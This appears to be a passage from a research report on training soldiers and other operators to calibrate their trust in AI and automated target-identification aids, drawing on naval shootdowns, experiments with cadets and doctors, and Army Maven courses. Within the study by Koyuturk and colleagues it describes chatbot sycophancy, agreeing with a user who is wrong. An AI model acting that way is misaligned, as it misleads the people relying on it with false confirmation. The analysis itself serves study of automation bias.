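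A drill that ends when the missile leaves the ship would not have covered those minutes, so crews could also rehearse who gives the order to stop, on which circuit, and what the firing ship does on hearing it. The second launch came about 40 seconds after the first, so even a quick order might have come too late for the second jet, but the drill would have helped if Gettysburg had fired at the third.

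Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF problem, which turned out to affect other ships. It has also started 15 training initiatives under its centre for surface-warfare tactics. It has published no results from them, and many of the conclusions in its report are redacted. As with Patriot after 2003, the effect of the new training will be hard to separate from that of the new software.

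### Whether operators have time to doubt

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions autonomous targeting tools as well as decision aids. One witness, Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that a person who approves an AI system's recommendation may have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. Oliverio (2026) reported on the hearing for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

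If she is right, a verification drill is nearly useless, because it consists of taking time to gather information. The Gettysburg engagement gives her objection some support, since it lasted a minute or two. But much of the information the crew lacked had been available to someone for hours. The log recorded the IFF faults, and people on the carrier knew which jets were still out and which lane they would use to return. If the outgoing watch had told the incoming one that a missing IFF reply meant little that night, the crew would have needed no extra time when the tracks appeared.

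So a drill for fast engagements should do most of its checking in advance. At each change of watch, the crew could review which equipment has failed since the last change, which aircraft are still in the air, and which type of evidence has therefore become unreliable. They could then use the last minute for one or two quick checks they had already chosen. This does not help against a surprise that nobody could have prepared for, such as the Tornado whose own crew did not know its IFF had failed.

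A ship's crew has to decide before the missile arrives. Analysts who use the kind of targeting system that worried the witnesses to approve buildings as targets face no such deadline, so their pace is mostly the commander's choice. Suppose an analyst receives 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes. If an honest check against independent sources takes 20 minutes, the analyst can do only 24. Training cannot close a gap of ten to one, so the commander would have to accept fewer targets, add nine more analysts, or admit that most approvals are a formality.

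The objection about information is also stronger there. An Aegis sailor can see the speed, height and IFF reply behind a label. An analyst who receives a target from software that combines many sources may not be able to see what the recommendation is based on. In that case, a drill can't teach the analyst to check the underlying data, and the analyst has to find separate evidence or approve the target on trust.

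Witnesses emphasised different responses. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA also warned about shortening the time for decisions. Joe Chapa, who studies the ethics of military technology at the University of Massachusetts Boston, called for specialised training and for systems that others can audit. His proposal partly supports Mysyshyn's point, since training alone will not give operators information they cannot get from the software. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, in War on the Rocks, goes further, arguing that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed. It therefore calls on allied governments to redesign oversight and agree now which judgments must stay with people.

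That article treats automated air defence as the closest precedent, because people set the limits in advance and the weapon then acts within them. Judging by Aegis, this precedent seems only partly reassuring. Setting limits in advance works if the people who set them know the state of the equipment, but on Gettysburg the people who needed to know that state didn't know it.

Auditing the system's recommendations could improve the next course, though it would not help an operator in the minute before firing. A record of each recommendation, its basis and whether it was right would show which conditions produce wrong labels. Instructors could then plant those errors in exercises instead of invented ones.

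## Teaching soldiers when and why a target-identification aid errs

Instructors can use an audit of an aid's past mistakes to teach soldiers how often it errs, in which conditions, and why. A Patriot crew in 2003 might have been taught what share of the aircraft labelled "hostile" were friendly, that aircraft descending towards the battery were at particular risk of being mislabelled, and that the rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were loose enough for such an aircraft to fit them. A crew can know any one of these without the others, and experiments suggest that they affect behaviour differently. In most of the experiments, participants acted as infantry soldiers and used an electronic aid to look for or identify other soldiers.

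### What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid labels 500 targets in clear daylight and 100 in blowing dust. It is right 98% of the time in daylight and 80% of the time in dust, so it gets 10 daylight labels and 20 dust labels wrong. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and a soldier who knows only that figure would expect about 5 wrong labels in dust instead of 20.

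The missing detail changes what the soldier should do. Suppose acting on a wrong label means a loss of 100 units, while checking a label means a loss of 8 units and always exposes an error. A soldier who knows only the overall 5% error rate expects to lose 5 units per unchecked label, so this soldier never checks and loses 3,000 units over the 600 labels. A soldier who knows about the dust checks those 100 labels, losing 800 units, and loses another 1,000 on the ten daylight errors, for a total of 1,800.

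Dust may also obscure the soldier's own view. If a check in dust catches only half the errors, the total rises to 2,800 and knowing about the dust saves just 200 units. Soldiers would then gain more from a check that works in dust, such as a radio call, than from a better estimate of the aid's accuracy.

Real aids often fail in this clustered way. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied sixty command-and-control teams, each made up of one person and two software agents, because many failures of real automation are systematic. Testers have to measure the clusters before anyone can teach soldiers about them. A tester who counted 20 errors in 100 labels the aid gave in dust could conclude only that the true error rate there was probably between 13% and 29%. Without any tests in dust, the error rate there would be unknown.

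### Searching photographs for a hidden soldier

Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma worked with the Army Research Laboratory on how people use an imperfect aid. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained one soldier, sometimes well camouflaged. After each photograph, a computer routine displayed "present" or "absent", and the students then gave their own answer with no time limit. The routine was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the researchers told the students about its reliability early on.

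Students erred on about 27% of the photographs that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right. The researchers concluded that people were more likely to err by relying on the aid than by ignoring it, and that the aid's reliability did not affect this bias.

The gap between 27% errors when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right shows that students followed the aid to some extent, but not that they followed it too much. If they would have erred on 20% of the photographs without help, the aid moved their error rate by seven points in each direction. If the two averages held for the group with the 90% aid, those students erred on about 14% of photographs (0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 27%), when copying every answer would have produced 10% errors. With the 60% aid, copying would have produced 40% errors, while the students erred on about 19% by the same calculation. These figures are rough because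 the researchers estimated the error rates from answers and confidence ratings together. They suggest that the students with the best aid followed it too little, at least if missing a soldier and seeing one who isn't there are equally serious, as the researchers had told them.

In related experiments from 1999, students answered before they saw the routine's answer. At the end they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the routine's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Of the students who had just learned that the routine had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment explained that they trusted the routine less than themselves.

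The stakes were low, since a student who erred on 20% of trials and turned down an aid that erred on 10% gave up about 50 cents. Students were also choosing whether they or the aid should do the whole job, not whether to accept one label. Still, the two sets of experiments used the same photographs and similar students, who relied on the aid too much when its verdict came first and too little when it came last. An instructor could therefore have trainees commit to an identification before the label appears, at least in training, where there is time.

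### A rifle-mounted device that identifies friends

Some armies have tried to give infantry a version of the IFF that aircraft carry. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with the IFF on USS Gettysburg, a reply confirms a friend, but a target that doesn't reply may still be friendly.

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian defence research on how people rely on a target-identification aid. In one part of this research, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions on uncertain evidence, to define the right amount of reliance. The theory separates how well people can tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how ready they are to shoot (response bias). The researchers estimated both from the share of enemies a participant shot and the share of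 friends shot by mistake, then compared the participant's response bias with the best possible one.

The best response bias depends on how often silence means an enemy and on what each mistake costs. The soldier should shoot only if the person's appearance favours "enemy" over "friend" by more than this ratio:

(chance that a silent figure is a friend ÷ chance that it is an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

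Suppose that two silent figures in three are enemies and that shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. The threshold ratio is then 1/2, so the soldier should shoot even at a figure that looks somewhat more like a friend. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad, the ratio is 5, and the figure has to look five times as much like an enemy as like a friend. With the same tenfold weighting, the ratio falls to 2.5 if four silent figures in five are enemies. A soldier who does not know how often silence means an enemy can find the right threshold only by luck.

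Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust in the device and reliance on it became appropriate. Bryant's summary does not report the size of these effects, and no one's life was at risk in the simulation. Participants' beliefs about the device's reliability were linked to their trust in it, and their trust to their reliance on it, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Similarly, Skitka's team found that students' beliefs about computers only weakly predicted their errors in a task with cockpit gauges.

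Telling people the aid's reliability helped here but not in the photograph experiment. The two groups of researchers measured reliance differently, which may fully explain the discrepancy. It may also matter that "present" reads like an answer, whereas people can't interpret silence until they are told the odds. Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that their students had heard the reliability figure too early, and proposed repeating it throughout the task.

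The Canadian project tried something close to that proposal by showing the device's reliability on its display. Participants told friends from enemies better when a graphic dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined the reliability with the identification instead of showing them separately. Unlike a figure taught in a classroom, a display can also keep up with changing conditions, provided that the device can calculate its own reliability. The USS Gettysburg crew would have needed a display that accounted for the IFF faults in the watch officer's log.

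Feedback about the operator's own trust looks less useful. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that such feedback did not help people use an automated aid more accurately, and added nothing to the benefits of making the aid more transparent.

The briefing before a patrol also influences soldiers' decisions. In another of the Canadian experiments, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. Those who had read about a general threat reported more hostile contacts but were not significantly better at spotting real ones, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for hostiles. What a unit has just heard about the enemy can therefore affect its decisions alongside any lesson about the device's reliability.

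### Why an explanation can increase reliance

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found that explaining why an aid might err can lead people to trust it and rely on it more, even when this is unwarranted. In three studies with Cameron University students and the Fort Sill photographs, students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

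The likely reason lies in the task. The routine looked for contrasts that suggested a person, so students might be told that it could mistake a tree's shadow for one. But they saw each photograph for only three-quarters of a second and could not go back to look for shadows, so they could not tell which of the routine's answers to doubt. The explanation only made the errors seem understandable, and therefore easier to forgive.

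Teaching why an aid errs is more useful when trainees can recognise the cause on the spot. A crew told that the software confuses descending jets with missiles can look for a descent if the screen shows altitude, and can check the label against other information, such as the position of the nearest airfield. If they can see neither, the explanation may only reassure them.

In the Berlin experiments, people who had seen the aid misdiagnose a fault checked it more closely afterwards. But an instructor who stages a failure and then explains it in a debriefing may remove some of that wariness. It is uncertain whether this happens in a course where trainees make real checks, since the students in the photograph studies had no checks to make. Instructors could guard against it by following the explanation at once with another scenario in which trainees have to find the same cause of failure themselves.

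### Deciding when to accept, check or override

Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman, who taught naval officers to criticise their own assessments, also developed a model of trust in decision aids with Raja Parasuraman, with Army helicopter crews in mind. Dzindolet and colleagues call this 1998 model especially promising. It defines trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the system is right in a given situation. A pilot's trust in an aid can therefore differ between open desert at noon and a valley full of radar echoes.

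A course built on this idea would teach crews when to accept a label, when to check it and when to override it. With the figures in the dust example, crews should accept a label when they put the chance of error below 8% and check it otherwise. If wrongly accepting a label and wrongly overriding one are equally harmful, they should override it when, after checking, they think it is more likely wrong than right. Instructors would teach the signs that distinguish these situations, then test crews on cases near the boundaries.

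Dzindolet and colleagues object that an aid's expected reliability means little without a standard to compare it with. A soldier who is right 70% of the time in dust should prefer the judgment of an aid that is right 80% of the time in the same dust, even though 80% sounds poor. So a course has to teach soldiers how well they themselves perform in each condition. The students who turned down the better routine had that comparison for the task as a whole, and most of them ignored it.

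The order of lessons may matter as well. Barnett's *Training People to Use Automation*, written for the US Army Research Institute, sets out a four-phase strategy. Instructors first show trainees what the automation can do for them, then widen the range of functions they use, then introduce its limitations and failures, and finally help trainees keep up skills that fade. Barnett wants instructors to show no failures in the first phase and to tell trainees who ask about reliability that the subject will come later.

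This order suits people who avoid automation, and the 2003 finding that early errors damage trust even in a good aid gives it some support. Barnett mentions an Army commander who used paper maps until his unit drove beyond the area they covered and he had to use the digital system. But operators of a weapon's identification aid are usually at risk of trusting it too much, and a long first phase in which everything works gives them the misleading record that produces over-trust. A unit that cuts the course short will cut the later phases. Barnett offers the strategy as guidance and reports no test of it.

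### Making the check a skill

Advice to check the aid in dust or near an airfield assumes that the soldier can do the check. French researchers Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, one of the few studies here that did not rely on students. They had 40 military aircrew fly a low-level route in virtual reality while simulated drones flew alongside and proposed targets.

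Every 90 seconds, the cockpit display showed a target, a reference point and a short statement of where one lay relative to the other. The aircrew had ten seconds to decide whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were wrong. After the first flight, 18 of the 40 aircrew spent 45 minutes at a desktop computer judging 160 more statements. After each answer, the computer showed them whether they had been right, with a compass to help them interpret the picture. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

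| | Wrong judgments, first flight | Wrong judgments, next day | Seconds per judgment, first flight | Seconds per judgment, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (18) | 48% | 25% | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Untrained (22) | 51% | 43% | 7.9 | 7.1 |

On the first flight, both groups of aircrew did about as well as chance. If a commander had ordered them to verify every proposal, even conscientious checking would not have shown which proposals were wrong. Training reduced the error rate by 15 percentage points more than a second flight alone did, and the trained aircrew also answered faster.

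The result is weak evidence about over-trust. Half the proposals were wrong, so the aircrew did not see the kind of good record that could lead them to over-trust the aid. Hurault and colleagues also do not report separately how often the aircrew accepted wrong proposals and how often they rejected correct ones. The trained group practised the same judgment that the test required, and the untrained group had no other activity during the 45 minutes.

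A 25% error rate is also too high for overruling a reliable aid. Suppose that 5% of a drone's proposals are wrong, and that a trained pilot misjudges a quarter of both the correct and the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the pilot would reject about 38 of the 50 wrong ones but also about 238 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one rejection in seven would be justified. The pilot's doubt is therefore a reason to look again, but not to cancel the target. If the drone were wrong 20% of the time, as the invented aid was in dust, about three rejections in seven would be justified, and the pilot's check would carry much more weight.

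### When an update changes the errors

What soldiers learn about how an aid errs applies only to the version they learned about. Suppose engineers retrain the aid in the dust example so that it is right 97% of the time in dust. It is still right 98% of the time in most daylight, but it now gets 20% of labels wrong at dusk, which covers 50 of the 500 daylight cases. It makes 22 errors in 600 labels instead of 30, so its overall accuracy rises from 95% to about 96%.

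| Which labels the soldier checks | Total loss, old version | Total loss, new version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 2,200 |
| All | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Only those in dust | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Only those at dusk | 3,300 | 1,600 |

Soldiers who keep checking in dust, as their course taught them, do worse with the improved aid than they did with the old one, and worse than soldiers who check nothing. Those who learned to check in dust most thoroughly are most at risk.

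Experience may not correct them quickly. Someone would have to check whether about 50 dust labels from each version were right to notice reliably that the aid's accuracy in dust had risen from 80% to 97%. People may also be slow to change their habits. In experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, which Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants ran a simulated juice-pasteurising plant and chose which subsystems to automate. They rarely changed their choice during a session, even after a subsystem had failed.

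Barnett recommends training people in the new procedures whenever software changes. But an update can change an aid's errors without changing its controls or procedures, so nothing prompts new training. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for the services to review training periodically, which leaves the same gap if an update arrives between reviews.

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, use Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning. Boeing had moved the engines on the wing, which changed how the aircraft flew. Marketing it as a new aircraft would have required costly pilot training, so Boeing used flight-control software to make it fly like the older 737. When a sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and one airliner crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. The pilots fought the automation, so they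 were not showing automation bias. Christianson and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to Boeing and the regulator, who assumed that the change was safe. An office that wants to field a weapon update quickly has a similar incentive to describe it as too small to need retraining.

Lessons about an aid's physical limits survive software updates better than others. A rifle-mounted device will get no reply from a friend with a dead transponder, whatever software it runs. Aids that learn from examples are more likely to change in unexpected ways when engineers retrain them. Instructors could teach physical limits in the basic course and put the rest in a short supplement for each version, listing the conditions in which errors have become more or less common. Crews would then need a few scenarios that contain the new errors and some that show where they can stop checking for old ones.

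The supplement depends on testers running both versions of the aid on the same cases before release, and on instructors having time to teach the results. Christianson and colleagues report that the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing is using machine learning to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, which can now take up to several years. If reprogramming an aid takes only a few months, a course that takes a year to rewrite will always describe an outdated version.

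## General lessons about AI: West Point cadets and practising doctors

A lesson about one aid's faults can go out of date with the next software update. A general lesson about AI should last longer, because it covers what many systems have in common, such as wrong answers stated as confidently as right ones. One course could also serve both an air-defence crew and an intelligence staff. It is less clear that general knowledge of AI makes people check a particular label when it matters. The most relevant evidence comes from cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and from doctors who use chatbots.

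### Cadets, civilians and an unidentified aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course. For a tiny amount of course credit, 236 of them completed a survey that took about 12 minutes. The cadets had to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

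After a cadet answered, a "team member" usually gave advice. The survey described it as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it. Whether the advice was right was random, regardless of the description, so about half of it was wrong.

The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. They were among the 9,000 adults in nine countries who did the same task in a 2022 survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against the guide.

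| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change their answer to match correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the first kind of error automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. On their reading, the cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the civilians and about the same amount of algorithm aversion.

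### What the percentages count

Each person had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice and the 702 civilians about 1,560. These numbers are close to the table's 516 and 1,592, so the percentages appear to be shares of all such rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone.

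The researchers also ran a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, comparing the two groups while holding constant age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The estimated error rates rose to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Dividing the 20 and 143 errors in the table by half the rounds gives almost the same rates (7.8% and 18.0%). These higher rates are the better guide to how often wrong advice misleads people because they leave out rounds with correct advice. If cadets and civilians were equally prone to the error, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in ninety such studies.

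Even these rates include some rounds in which a person's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it. Cadets probably had fewer of those rounds, so their real advantage may have been larger.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, because they seem to count everyone who did not switch to the correct advice, including people whose first answer was already correct. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, and if they did as well later, they already had the right answer in about 199 of the 258. Those rounds, in which they had no correction to reject, would make up most of the 229 cases of "aversion". Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the advice from confidence in one's own answer. The match between 44.4% and 45.1% is therefore poor evidence that cadets take good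 advice as readily as civilians do.

### Whether education made the difference

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. All cadets learn to work with AI tools, go through basic military training and expect to use such tools in combat. The cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on a short AI quiz. They were also warier of AI, and more of them disagreed than agreed that it is on balance more accurate than people. Among civilians, the share who agreed was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed.

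But no one was assigned to receive or go without this education. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of those contacted took part. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The cadets also answered three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become widespread.

Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has probably changed little since 2022, especially outside the United States. The first point is sound about the difficulty of the task, but it does not address how willing people are to take an algorithm's advice. The second fits poorly with their own remark that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores.

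The cadets may simply have been better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to accept someone else's answer. In the nine-country survey, people with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

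The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the regression controlled for practice scores. However, a score based on five two-way choices is a crude measure of skill. Luck probably accounts for more than half of the variation in scores between people, so the adjustment would remove only part of the effect of skill.

Skill at the task also partly protected the radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues tested. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong advice cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. If the cadets' advantage came from similar skill, an armed force would gain more from extra practice in recognising aircraft than from lectures on AI.

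If education about AI protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors. The researchers combined each person's quiz result, exposure to the subject and experience with AI tools into a single index of AI background, but it did not predict errors in their regression. This is only weak evidence against their interpretation. The index covers things like following AI news and writing code, but not whether someone has learned to verify an algorithm's output. The cadets also shared the same core education, and any effect it had on all of them would show up as an effect of West Point, not of the index. Finally, the regression modelled only a steadily rising or falling effect, so it could have missed one that rises and then falls.

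Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. But in this experiment "extensively tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest, so the cadets were responding to the adviser's reputation. Patriot crews also trusted their system's reputation before 2003.

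### The risk of knowing a little

Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that automation bias would rise and then fall as people learn more about AI. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They expected beginners to avoid AI because it is unfamiliar, people with some knowledge to trust it too much, and experts to know when to question it.

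People with the least AI background had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to about 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to about 16% for those with the most. For familiarity alone, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, the figures were about 19%, 29% and 22%.

If learning has this effect on individuals, a short course could do harm. A targeting officer who has never used AI and distrusts it might trust it too much after a two-day introduction, even if the lectures covered its limits. But there are several reasons to doubt that the survey shows such an effect.

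Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A rise in changed answers from 20% to 25% could therefore mean that people with some AI knowledge were more gullible, or that they were better at accepting corrections. Horowitz and Kahn did look at accuracy among people with low practice scores. Of the changes that either corrected a mistake or introduced one, about 50% were corrections among those with little AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. That supports the idea that knowledge helps, at least for people who are bad at the task.

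The fall at the top of the scale is also less certain than it looks. In Horowitz and Kahn's regression, the log-odds that a person changes an answer vary with 1.289x − 1.547x², where x is the AI background index, which runs from 0 to 1. This expression peaks at about x = 0.42. If the rate is 20% at x = 0, it falls to 16% only at x = 1, but no respondent scored above 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%. The regression therefore implies that the respondents who knew most about AI changed their answers about as often as those who knew least.

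Kahn and colleagues suggest that the West Point cadets are further along the curve than civilians and so closer to good calibration. The cadets' average index was 0.41, which on this formula is almost exactly where people defer to AI most. This comparison is rough, because the researchers weighted the parts of the index differently for the cadets, and the unadjusted averages in the nine-country survey peaked earlier, at around 0.2. Because it is unclear which side of the peak the cadets are on, the curve can hardly explain why they made fewer errors.

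The survey also compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course, so it cannot show how a course affects beginners.

### Doctors who had studied AI's limits

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design of a trial in Pakistan that came closer to testing this, because all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

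The researchers gave each doctor six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. Doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen doctors and left the recommendations unaltered for the other 22. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the chatbot. Three physicians then scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in.

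*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

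Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the wrong advice lowered the second group's scores by about 23 points on each case it affected. Twenty hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation, clearly did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice.

The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained doctors. Untrained doctors might have lost 40 points per affected case, which would mean the course nearly halved the loss, or they might have lost the same 23 points as the trained doctors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation because all of them had studied AI.

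Some of the 23-point difference may also have arisen because the comparison group had correct recommendations, which probably raised its scores. If doctors with no chatbot would have scored 75% (an invented figure), correct advice would have added about 10 points and wrong advice would have taken away about 13. A third group working without the chatbot would have separated the two effects, as the group working by hand did in the Berlin life-support experiments.

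A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a change to the display instead. The researchers gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and again planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, plus a percentage and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated using three other language models. Doctors who saw these ratings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

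Both groups had studied AI, so the ratings added something their training had not. The Canadian experiments that displayed the reliability of a rifle-mounted device had a similar result. A weapon system would need an equally independent source of ratings. Three language models from different developers may well disagree about a diagnosis that one of them got wrong, but three classifiers using data from the same jammed radar could all make the same mistake.

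### Trials of the lesson itself

Few studies have compared people before and after a general lesson about AI, or with and without one, and most of those involved students or members of the public. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with a chatbot, both before and after a lesson on writing prompts. Some people had a general lesson, and others learned about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong.

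After the lessons, the chatbot gave better advice because it copied people's wrong rankings less often. But the lessons did not stop errors from spreading through the conversation. This danger differs from a wrong label on a console, because the mistake starts with the person and the chatbot then appears to confirm it. If an officer expecting an attack, as on USS Vincennes, shared a suspicion about an aircraft with a sycophantic chatbot, the chatbot's agreement could look like independent evidence.

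A short lesson can change how people behave, at least for a while. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop that changed how middle-school pupils used a chatbot for a science task. The researchers recommend teaching practical habits as well as facts about AI, and judging the results by both pupils' behaviour and questionnaires.

Questionnaires can easily mislead a course's organisers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 adults played the part of a language model in training and then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 adults who had a different lesson. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because both lessons covered AI's limitations. An organiser could report higher literacy and lower trust without knowing whether anyone had become better at spotting a wrong answer. (The researchers'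 own interest was in how easily AI could persuade people.)

People are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* compares the diagnostic accuracy of 185 medical students before and after they used AI. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups said the AI had influenced them more than the remaining students did, so the students who became less accurate knew it had influenced them but apparently not that it had misled them. The students gained on average, but gains and losses might not balance in a targeting cell, because one person's better judgment on one target does not help the people struck because of another's mistake.

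No armed force appears to have published an experiment comparing soldiers it had taught about automation bias with soldiers it had not yet taught. Kahn and colleagues describe their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but it did not test training.

### What targeting staffs now learn

Meanwhile, many more soldiers have begun to use AI. The US military's main AI software, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command has reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill 2026,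 *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

At Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, the Army's staff college has introduced a 48-hour elective on AI, which 130 officers took in 2026. Nearly two-thirds of them had little or no experience of using AI in an operational setting. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026), an article from the US military's news service, compares the course to rifle training, which teaches soldiers how the weapon works and what to do when it malfunctions. Students learn how developers build and train language models, then build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) for problems in their next units.

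The Army's Maven courses go further in this direction. The 10th Mountain Division at Fort Drum, New York, designed a five-day course because the Army was not producing enough people who could build tools in Maven. EIN Presswire's *Building the Builders*, a reposted Army release, reports that the first class trained 33 soldiers and civilians, and that the division plans to produce more than 200 builders within a year. The students' tools include a targeting dashboard, linked to intelligence feeds, for artillery and other long-range weapons.

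Instructors from 11 Army training centres took a version of the course in May 2026. DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026) lists its core subjects as importing, converting and displaying data. In a two-week advanced course in July, students learned to build chat tools that answer questions about operational data. They said these tools cut the time to find information from hours to seconds, according to EIN Presswire's *Advance Builder Course boosts Soldiers’ data skills, strengthens operational readiness* (2026).

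The Army's accounts of these courses emphasise building tools quickly, and the release on the advanced course does not mention practice in catching wrong answers. Press releases are weak evidence of what a course teaches, and units may teach verification elsewhere. But an officer who can find in seconds what used to take hours has fewer chances to notice that a source is old or that two reports conflict. The advanced course would be a good place to plant a few false answers in the data tools and see which students check the underlying documents.

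Building a tool may teach its builder some caution. Someone who has connected a dashboard to its sources knows which feeds update hourly and which weekly. Colleagues who see only the finished dashboard don't know this, and they might be the ones who nominate targets. They would need specific instruction on it, as soldiers do for any identification aid, and the builder is probably the only person who could give it.

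The Army could also use these courses to test, at little cost, whether general AI lessons reduce automation bias. If the 10th Mountain Division decided by lot who trains early in the year and who trains late, those still waiting would form a fair comparison group. Instructors could give both groups the same recommendations to review, with five wrong ones among many right ones. If the course cut the share of wrong recommendations people accept from 18% to 8%, the same gap as between the civilians and the cadets, a test with about 60 people in each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That assumes a modest correlation (0.2) between one person's answers. The Army could also count how many correct recommendations each group rejected, as long as it left out the rounds in which people already agreed with the machine.

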